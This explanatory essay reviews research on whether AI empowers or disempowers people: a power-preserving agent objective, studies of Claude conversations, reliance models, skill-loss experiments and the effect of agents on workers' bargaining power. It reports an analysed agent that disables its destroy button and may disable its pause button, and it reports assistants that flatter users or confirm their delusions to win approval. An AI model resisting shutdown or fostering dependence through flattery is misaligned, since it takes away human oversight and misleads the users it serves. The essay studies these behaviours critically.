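In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham propose combining people's power into a total that gives the most weight to those with the least power. Adding someone with unlimited power would not change this total. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the total is weighted toward the least powerful. With ξ at 10, if one person loses her only bit of power, no gain to 1,023 others who have 1 bit each can make up for it.

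They then combine the totals over time and over possible futures:

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u\ge 0}\gamma^{u}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

P_u is the population's total power u steps from now, and γ discounts later steps. The term with η (eta) acts as a penalty that grows quickly as power falls. The agent adds up the penalties within each possible future, applies the exponent ρ (rho) to each sum and averages the results over all futures. A lower average means more long-term power.

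Suppose η and ρ are both 1 and there are two periods with no discounting. A steady 2 bits gives a penalty of 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.5. If power is 4 bits in the first period and 0 in the second, the average is still 2 bits but the penalty is 1.06. A coin toss between 4 bits in both periods and 0 in both also gives 1.06. The agent therefore prefers steady and certain power. Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms allow only a few kinds of formula here, but some of those would make the agent indifferent to risk or risk-seeking. They chose a kind that makes it cautious because they wanted that behaviour.

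The agent also maximises this quantity only softly, usually taking the highest-rated action but sometimes taking others. An action rated one bit higher than another is 2^β times as likely, where β sets how strictly the agent follows the measure. Any measure of power will leave something out, so an agent that always took the highest-rated action would tend to find actions that the measure overrates.

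Softness has its own risk, because the agent may sometimes choose the worse action. With β at 10, it prefers the better of two such actions by 1,024 to 1. But if it faces the same choice a thousand times, it has about a 62% chance of taking the worse action at least once, which can do permanent harm if that action is irreversible.

### What such an agent would do

Heitzig and Potham derive some of the agent's behaviour mathematically, but only in very simple models with one person each. In one model, the agent decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. An agent that maximised information-theoretic empowerment would offer as many as possible, but theirs limits the number. If she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option, their agent offers about 19. With that many options, she gets what she wants only about 53% of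 the time, so the agent may still offer her more than she would like.

In another model, the agent can ask a person to confirm her command before obeying it. Suppose she gives the wrong command, or answers wrongly, 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%. Asking once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the agent asks once and then obeys. Heitzig and Potham argue from this case, but do not prove, that they should expect the agent to hesitate before irreversible actions more generally, because carrying one out removes the person's chance to change her mind.

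The agent also has a reason to commit in advance to how it will act, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. Heitzig and Potham prove this for a fully maximising agent and a perfectly rational person. To encourage such commitments, an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), had the agent assume that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out.

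In their most troubling result, the agent controls whether a person can pause or destroy it. It usually leaves the pause button on and disables the destroy button, because destroying the agent would permanently remove the help it gives her. Instrumental convergence predicts the same behaviour, since an agent that wants people to be powerful has to stay in operation to achieve its goal.

The agent leaves its pause button working only if it expects to be paused rarely enough. If the person has 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it, then by the published calculation the agent disables the button once it expects to be paused for more than about one step in eleven. That limit seems too high, because the proof raises the amount of power to a negative exponent, whereas the formula for L puts power in the exponent of 2. With ξ and η at 1, the formula for L gives a limit of about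 one step in a thousand. By either calculation, the more someone relies on the agent, the less time it can expect to be paused before it disables the button. The owner of the kitchen firm had the same problem once she could no longer replace her purchasing agents, and the test for delegation would count this as a loss of power.

Heitzig and Potham also describe behaviour that they do not formally analyse. They expect the agent to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and to split resources equally between people unless extra resources bring sharply increasing power. They warn that it might gain power faster than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand. They suggest a penalty to discourage the agent from raising people's scores by misleading them about each other.

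### Objections

People sometimes want fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can no longer go on holiday wherever they like, and that an assistant should not discourage them from having children for that reason. Heitzig and Potham's agent gives some weight to having a child, but only as one of many possible goals.

Their total creates another problem if the population can grow. When ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1 bit. If they have a child who also has 2 bits, the total drops to 0.42 bits, although nobody has lost any power. Every additional person with less than unlimited power lowers the total, so the agent would have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics will probably cause difficulties. They also suggest letting the agent serve its user's actual goals, provided that long-term human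 power does not fall. That would make the agent less paternalistic in many cases, but it would not solve the problem of births.

An agent that ignores people's actual goals might also empower someone who wants to hurt others. Heitzig and Potham reply that the agent would count the victims' losses, and heavily if they ended up with little power. But the agent would weigh those losses against the gains, so it could still empower such a person. Suppose a tool would raise one person's power from 3 bits to 4, with some chance that she uses it to reduce another person's from 3 bits to 0. Over a single period, with the parameters at 1, the agent gains by handing over the tool unless that chance exceeds about 7%. Raising ξ to 3 lowers the limit to about 0.2%. ξ therefore determines how much danger the agent may impose on one person for another's benefit.

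The people who deploy the agent may themselves have harmful goals. Myers and colleagues note that a developer could easily choose a single person to empower, or reverse the sign in their method so that the agent minimises someone's power. Their example is a politician who uses the method against opponents.

The agent also relies on its model of how people act, and it judges its own success by the same model. Suppose the person choosing from the menu is only about 2.7 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option, but the agent believes the figure is 20. It offers her 19 options, and she gets the one she wants 13% of the time. With two options, she would get it 73% of the time. The agent would still believe it had given her the best menu unless it compared what she wanted with what she got.

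People may also lose the ability to manage without a helpful agent, like the driver who could no longer find the route alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as if it might break down at any step, or turn into one that minimises human power. The agent would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it. If this worked, people would lose less by pausing the agent, and it would have less reason to disable the button. The proposal is only a sketch so far, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

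## Do today's AI assistants empower or disempower the people who use them?

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give high ratings to answers that leave them worse off. Someone who is angry with her sister may like an assistant that tells her she is right, even if she isn't. The first large-scale evidence on how often this happens comes from conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude.

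### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, the three parts of their definition of situational disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone really values or what they did afterwards, the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

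AI models did the reading, which protected users' privacy. A small model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. If Claude left a mistaken statistic uncorrected, the potential for false beliefs was mild. If it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, the potential was severe. Anthropic published the approximate rates in a summary of the research:

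| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Personal topics were the riskiest. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. In the worst cases, Claude agreed emphatically that a user was the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. It also wrote complete messages for people to send to their partners, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Users usually asked for this kind of help and rarely objected to the responses.

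Some people appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message never tell the assistant.

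The rates of severe potential are also uncertain. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This is decent agreement, but such a small check can't rule out occasional mistakes, which matter a lot when severe ratings are rare. About 1,140 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the others, nearly half of the 1,140 would be false alarms. There were also errors in the other direction, as the small model threw out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test.

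Even with better ratings, relying on single transcripts would be a problem. Suppose a woman asks whether she should leave her husband, and Claude says yes. She may have decided months ago and discussed it with three friends, or she may be letting Claude decide. The transcript could be the same in both cases. It also can't show what she would have done without Claude, or whether she asks Claude about every other decision. Because the researchers did not count conversations that made people more powerful, we can't tell from their results whether Claude empowers its users on balance.

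Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started sending ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

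Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were lower than average when people seemed to have acted against their values, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign of such actions. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false.

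An assistant trained directly on these ratings could learn to disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. The model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt, and its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Training with a preference model may therefore not make the problem much worse, but it probably won't fix it.

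### How other assistants compare

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It tested whether an assistant asks a question when a request lacks crucial information, respects the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning, and declines to act as a romantic partner or a professional such as a financial adviser.

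OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another OpenAI model, o3, scored the answers by deducting points from 10. In one test, a student wants to understand why a measure of her statistical model's fit keeps falling as she adds variables, but asks the assistant not to explain it directly. One assistant explained it anyway and scored 0. Another suggested that she add random variables to a small dataset and watch what happened, and scored 10.

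Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting values. Scores varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models scored 60% for leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's scored 18%. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest for respecting values, at 25% compared with 56% for Meta's.

That last result depends on an odd test. The simulated users cared a great deal about something arbitrary, such as palindromes, and had to choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. An assistant lost points for steering them towards the money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values so that the models' safety rules would not affect the results, but a good friend might ask someone whether she really wants to turn down a better salary for the sake of palindromes. An assistant also loses points for recommending a decision even if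 the user has thought hard about it and wants a second opinion, although by the test for delegation she keeps her power if she can assess the advice and reject it.

People also disagree about which answers support a user's agency. The researchers asked 468 people to rate 900 answers. A typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The o3 model's agreement with the human average was 0.58, so it is a reasonable stand-in for these raters, but the scores partly reflect the researchers' own view of agency.

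The scores also go out of date quickly. Several Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for declining inappropriate relationships, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Clarifying questions became more common over the same period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is among the newest models tested, so these scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use in late 2026.

### How reliance could build up

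Each of these tests covers only one exchange, but an answer that does no harm by itself may make a person less likely to question the next one. Oberman models this with a number, ε, which is the fraction of the time that she does what her adviser suggests. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway. After each message, her reliance changes as follows:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

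Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If she follows the adviser 50% of the time, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0, she will follow it 55% of the time after the next message.

The adviser tries to maximise her approval, and she approves more of an adviser she relies on. In each round, it can give the most useful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that does, perhaps by flattering her. In Oberman's example, flattery lowers her approval by 0.1 units in the current round. If she starts with no reliance, it also raises her approval by 0.01 units in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later gains are worth about 0.097 in total, less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser does better not to flatter her. With 16 rounds, the later gains are worth about 0.102,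 so flattery becomes the better choice.

Oberman's main result is that the same adviser with the same reward can be safe in short relationships and build dependence in longer ones. The switch at 16 rounds makes almost no practical difference, though, because the adviser would flatter her only once, and she would then follow it 1% of the time. The danger comes from much longer relationships. If this one never ended, his formula implies that the adviser would flatter her for 64 rounds, until she followed it about 47% of the time. If the adviser valued each round only 1% less than the one before, it would continue until she followed it about 90% of the time.

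Checking the adviser once, before anyone uses it, would not prevent this. Oberman shows that limiting her reliance on the adviser would limit how far she could fall below what she could otherwise guarantee herself, and that wiping its memory often enough would remove its reason to flatter her. Neither measure would undo the results of bad advice she had already taken. Memory wipes would also remove useful knowledge about her, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a limit on how often a person follows advice.

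The model relies on some strong assumptions. The adviser plans for approval over the whole relationship. The woman either follows a suggestion or ignores it, so she never uses it to form a better plan of her own. Her goals stay the same and her skills never fade. In the example, a useful answer also builds no reliance, whereas real people often come to rely on an adviser because it is usually right. The ratings of Claude fit the idea that people approve of answers that could disempower them, but they don't show that Claude plans ahead to make people dependent. The model works better as a warning about what developers should avoid rewarding than as a description of current assistants.

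### What people can do once the assistant is gone

Experiments can test for the loss of skill that Oberman leaves out. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group ask GPT-5 for help. GPT-5 had the correct solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more. People who had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

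Part of this gap may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. In a second experiment with 585 people, everyone took a screening test before the assistant was available. The gap shrank to 0.2 standard deviations (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

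The smaller gap is more reliable, and it appeared after a session of about 15 minutes. It probably reflects missed practice more than lost ability, because people who copied answers had not practised the harder problems. Participants who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no assistant. But participants chose how to use GPT-5, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

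*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that avoided that problem by choosing the type of help for about a thousand high-school students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without the tutor they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI help. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the students without AI help. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice did not produce a detectable gain in what students could do alone.

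Experienced workers can also learn less when they use AI. According to Fan, professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned without it, and they did not finish significantly faster. In another experiment, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had been free to use a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others.

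Other experiments favour AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised people's scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. Some of the benefit remained a week later. But people with access to AI were more likely to break the rules in the first test, which could have inflated their scores. Fan, who appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the gains went mostly to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, and that people who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

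The largest benefit in Fan's review came from an assistant that coached people but did none of the task for them. In an experiment with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while the assistant assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

There is less evidence about long-term use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly. Users who had qualified for elite competitions did not show this pattern, perhaps because they used AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved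 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. People in both studies chose how much to use AI, so the differences may arise because weaker or less motivated people used it more.

AI can also improve or damage people's judgement. Sturgeon and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became less willing to make peace. The effect seems to depend on whether the assistant challenges or confirms a mistaken belief.

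### When help becomes a loss of control

The evidence suggests that AI assistants affect different users differently. Most conversations with Claude showed no sign of disempowerment, and some ways of using AI leave people more capable. But people who let an assistant do all their thinking can lose skill, and they may like the assistant even as this happens.

Losing a skill does not always disempower a person, as Sharma and colleagues argue about satellite navigation. The loss matters more when she needs the skill to notice mistakes. A programmer who never learned how a library works may not see that the assistant's code will delete her files. She can still keep control if a colleague or a good set of tests would catch the error.

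When a woman uses an AI assistant to write a message to her husband, other people are less able than she is to check whether it says what she means, so she has to check it herself. Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for disempowerment in personal conversations, which are therefore also where she most needs her own judgement.

How often a user follows advice is therefore a poor measure of her control. Suppose 90% of an assistant's advice is good. One user accepts 95% of both the good and the bad advice. Another accepts 95% of the good advice but only 20% of the bad. The first follows the assistant 95% of the time and the second about 88%, so they look almost equally dependent, but the second rejects 80% of the bad advice and the first only 5%. Oberman's ε can't separate them properly, because his model assumes a person is just as likely to follow bad advice as good. The fraction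 experiments can't either, because GPT-5 already had the right answers. A better experiment would give people an assistant for several months, include some bad advice that could do no real harm, and measure whether they became worse at rejecting it.

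## What happens to workers' bargaining power when an agent can do the job?

People can lose power to an AI agent they have never used. The experienced buyer at the kitchen firm lost her influence because agents could do the purchasing, and she could lose it while she still had her job. Economists would call this a loss of bargaining power, the ability to get good terms in a negotiation.

### What each side can fall back on

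A worker who negotiates with a firm compares its offer with what she would get if the talks failed, which economists call her outside option. It might be another job, self-employment or unemployment benefit. The firm's outside option is the profit it could make without her.

The standard formula comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published his solution to the bargaining problem in 1950. Each side gets the value of its outside option, and the two divide whatever is left over. The worker's wage is then

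$$w=b+\beta\,(y-b-f)$$

Here y is the value of what she produces, b is her outside option and f is the firm's. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures her strength in the negotiation itself, which depends on things like how long she can hold out. If the two sides are equally strong, β is 1/2.

Suppose the buyer produces $100,000 a year for the kitchen firm and could earn $40,000 elsewhere, and the firm gets nothing from the job without her. Employing her creates $60,000 more than the two outside options together. She gets half of that on top of her $40,000, so her wage is $70,000.

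Now suppose an agent could do the same job for $50,000. The owner could keep $50,000 without the buyer, so only $10,000 is left to divide, and the wage falls to $45,000. The owner gains $25,000 a year because she could replace the buyer, even though she doesn't. If the agent costs only $30,000, there is no deal, because the buyer wants at least $40,000 and the owner will pay at most $30,000.

Once an agent can do all the same work as the buyer, the value of her output no longer affects her wage. If she and the owner have equal bargaining power, her wage is halfway between what she could earn elsewhere and what the agent costs. If good purchasing became worth $200,000 to the firm, she would still get $45,000 and the owner would keep the whole increase.

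If AI instead raises the buyer's output to $150,000 but cannot work without her, the firm's outside option is still zero and her wage rises to $95,000. But a tool that makes her more productive may also be able to do much of the job alone. If the firm could make $80,000 from the tool without her, her wage would be $55,000. She would produce 50% more than she did before AI and earn about a fifth less.

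| Amounts in thousands of dollars | Output with her | Firm's profit without her | Wage | Firm's loss if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Agent does her job for 50 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Agent does her job for 30 | 100 | 70 | no deal | none |
| AI helps her but can't work alone | 150 | 0 | 95 | 55 |
| AI helps her and can partly replace her | 150 | 80 | 55 | 15 |

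The last column matters for more than pay. Before AI, the owner would have lost $30,000 a year if the buyer left, so the owner had good reason to give way when the buyer refused to deal with an unsafe factory. With an agent available for $50,000, the owner would lose only $5,000. The buyer would also lose only $5,000 by leaving, but that is because her job now pays little more than her alternative.

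Workplace automation empowers a worker if it makes her better able to get the pay and conditions she wants, and disempowers her if it makes her less able. When she and the firm have equal bargaining strength, the formula implies that her wage rises only if AI adds more to her output and her outside option combined than to the profit the firm would make without her.

Her outside option could get worse or better. If other firms can use the same agent, they may offer her $30,000 instead of $40,000, and her wage at the kitchen firm then drops from $45,000 to $40,000. If nearly every employer could use the agent, wages could fall across the whole economy. But if AI lets her run a purchasing service that earns her $80,000, she is better off than she was at the start, whatever the kitchen firm does.

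Nash's formula may exaggerate how early the threat of an agent starts to reduce pay. In another common model, the two sides take turns making offers, and an outside option matters only if someone would do better by taking it. The buyer and the owner would then split the $100,000 equally, and an agent costing $60,000 would not change her wage. Once the agent cost less than $50,000, every further drop in its price would cut her pay by the same amount, until her pay reached $40,000 and she left. A cheap agent leaves her worse off in both models, but in the second her pay may hold steady for years and then fall quickly.

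### Who decides how the work is done

An employer can also use AI to take decisions away from a worker without cutting her pay. Software can record how fast she works, choose her next task and score the result. According to research cited in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), systems like these can increase a firm's control over its workers.

To find out which parts of people's jobs AI is likely to affect, Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks that the workers knew well. They then had the language model GPT-4o rate about 10,000 tasks in the same way. They used a measure based on AI patents to separate tasks that AI could probably do or greatly speed up from those it probably couldn't.

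The tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first rough layout, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed tasks involved more face-to-face contact and attention to other people's feelings. This goes against the usual hope that machines will do the drudgery and leave the interesting parts to people.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers used only the human ratings, the difference in creativity disappeared, although the differences in happiness and freedom remained. They also counted average differences as small as 0.1 points on a five-point scale. And workers may keep tasks that are exposed to AI. An art director, for example, might use it to try out more layouts of her own.

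Workers want to hand over some of their tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks and found that they were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. They mostly chose repetitive, low-value tasks. The figure is a share of tasks, not working hours, so we can't tell from it how much of a typical week people would give up.

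Workers rarely get to choose which of their tasks are automated. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, software vendors and technical teams usually decide, often under pressure to cut costs. They suggest tools that let workers mark the parts of their job they want to do themselves. They think the main danger is "mass demoralization", not mass unemployment. But the two are connected, because a worker the firm could easily replace is in a poor position to insist on keeping the parts she enjoys.

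Some workers may end up mainly checking what a machine has produced. Anthropic's programmers have gone some way towards this, as Claude writes so much of the company's code that human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A reviewer in that position has some bargaining power because the work can't go ahead without her approval, but only until an agent can do the reviewing. She has less say over the work itself, because the agents have already chosen the approach and the amount they produce sets her pace. Some of the experiments on skill suggest that she may also become worse at finding mistakes if she stops writing code herself.

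### How much work agents do alone

An employer's threat to replace a worker with an agent is convincing only if the agent can do the job. AI companies use their own agents heavily, so their experience provides early evidence of what agents can do, though these companies also benefit from making their agents sound capable.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. Running time counts hours spent on a hopeless approach the same as hours spent solving the problem, so these figures don't show that agents now do three quarters of the research.

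Autonomous labour requires an agent to do a whole job without help, and the figures for that are less impressive. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided what to research.

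The agents were also expensive. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. If a company paid those prices for agents that still needed supervision, its threat to replace an employee earning $70,000 would be weak. The threat would be stronger if prices fell or the agents needed less help.

OpenAI's report also describes people becoming less needed without being replaced. Several teams at the company used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. The team's members still have useful work, but their colleagues depend on them less.

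In January 2026, Anthropic reported that just over half of conversations on Claude's website were augmentation, in which people learn something, get feedback or work through a task with Claude. Customers who connect Claude to their own software mostly used it for automation.

These categories describe what happens in a conversation, so they are a poor guide to bargaining power. If a manager spends an hour improving a market report with Claude, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if she used to pay an analyst to write the report. AI helps the manager with her work, but it also gives her an outside option when she negotiates with the analyst.

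### Have employers stopped hiring?

If agents could already replace many workers, payroll records should show job losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

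The 19% is a relative loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others, according to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. Nearly half of that gap comes from the growth in young workers' employment in the other occupations.

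Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it more to support their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Employment also fell for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. This fits the bargaining model, because an employer can more easily do without someone whose knowledge is already written down.

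Nash's formula predicts that people who keep their jobs will earn less once an agent can do the work, but so far employment has changed much more than base pay. The agents may not yet be good enough to threaten most people who already have jobs, or firms may find it easier to leave a vacancy open than to cut someone's salary. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which an employer can reduce more quietly.

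It is unclear how much of the employment gap AI caused. The Harvard economist David Deming argues that junior hiring began to fall about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he suspects remote work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes him and describes a New York Federal Reserve analysis. It found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

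Deming's point about timing is a good reason to doubt that AI started the decline. It explains less well why the gap kept widening between 2025 and 2026, long after the pandemic had made remote work common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they control for remote work and interest rates, or when they leave out technology firms. But AI can also do many of the jobs that people can do from home on a computer, so the two causes are hard to separate.

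Brynjolfsson and colleagues give other reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and part of the difference in trends appeared before generative AI was widely used. They call their findings descriptive patterns and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

Other research is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. These declines began in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so Deming's objection applies to them too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI. This suggests that something other than AI has weakened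 the job market for young people in general, but it doesn't explain why the more exposed occupations have fallen behind the others.

Employers report a modest effect from AI. In a 2026 survey described in NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market*, just over a quarter said that AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. Slightly more than half had discussed using AI for some of those tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change. Even before an employer replaces anyone, an applicant has less bargaining power if the employer believes it will soon be able to manage without her.

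The evidence is strongest that the gap in young people's employment is real and that AI has probably contributed to it, but it is too weak to estimate AI's share precisely. The gap could matter more later, because experienced workers are protected partly by what they learned on the job, and someone who never gets a first job can't learn it. If firms train too few beginners, today's experienced workers may become scarce and gain bargaining power, while the next generation has less than they did.

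### What workers have won

Workers can try to limit how an employer uses AI, or make it harder for the employer to do without them. California has tried both. On 30 September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that unions sponsored the law and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

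If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person has to confirm the decision using the underlying information or other evidence. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied on the system. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in her file that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's result against her.

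The legislature weakened the law before passing it. Earlier drafts would have let workers sue for damages, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, according to HR Dive. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

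SB 947 protects a worker against careless dismissal, but her employer can still decide, after careful human thought, to give her job to an agent. The firm's outside option therefore stays the same, and so does her wage in the bargaining model. The law does help her in a way the model leaves out, since a worker who can find out why software rated her poorly has a better chance of correcting the rating.

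Newsom signed a second law, SB 951, that deals with replacement more directly. From January 2027, when a large employer announces mass layoffs caused wholly or substantially by automation, it must say which job functions it is automating and with what kind of technology. The state will publish summaries of these notices, which could help unions and researchers. But in the payroll data, firms have mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, which doesn't trigger a notice. The law also requires a state study of AI's effect on hiring, which may provide some of the missing information.

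Another of the new laws bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety. The ban does not cover ordinary tracking of how fast people work, which is probably a more common way of controlling them.

Some of California's other laws limit what an employer could do without its workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that prohibits California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees to be people. A third requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. If a ban like the university's applied to the kitchen firm, the buyer's wage would return to its original $70,000, because the owner could no longer replace her with the agent.

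A private firm might not be able to keep paying that wage. If rivals elsewhere use agents and cut their prices, the buyer's work may be worth only $70,000 to the firm instead of $100,000. Her wage would then fall to $55,000, still more than the $45,000 she would get without the ban. If the value of her work fell below $40,000, the ban would no longer save her job. A public university faces less of this pressure, but if an agent could do the work as well for less, taxpayers and students bear the extra cost.

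Unions can also negotiate their own rules. Under the contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, studios can't require writers to use AI software and must tell them if any material they're given came from AI. Ranjit and colleagues recommend bargaining over AI before a firm adopts it, and giving unions technology representatives with access to information about how the systems allocate and judge work. SB 947 allows a union to explicitly waive the law's protections in a contract. A strong union could trade them for something its members value more, but a weak one might be pressured to give them up.

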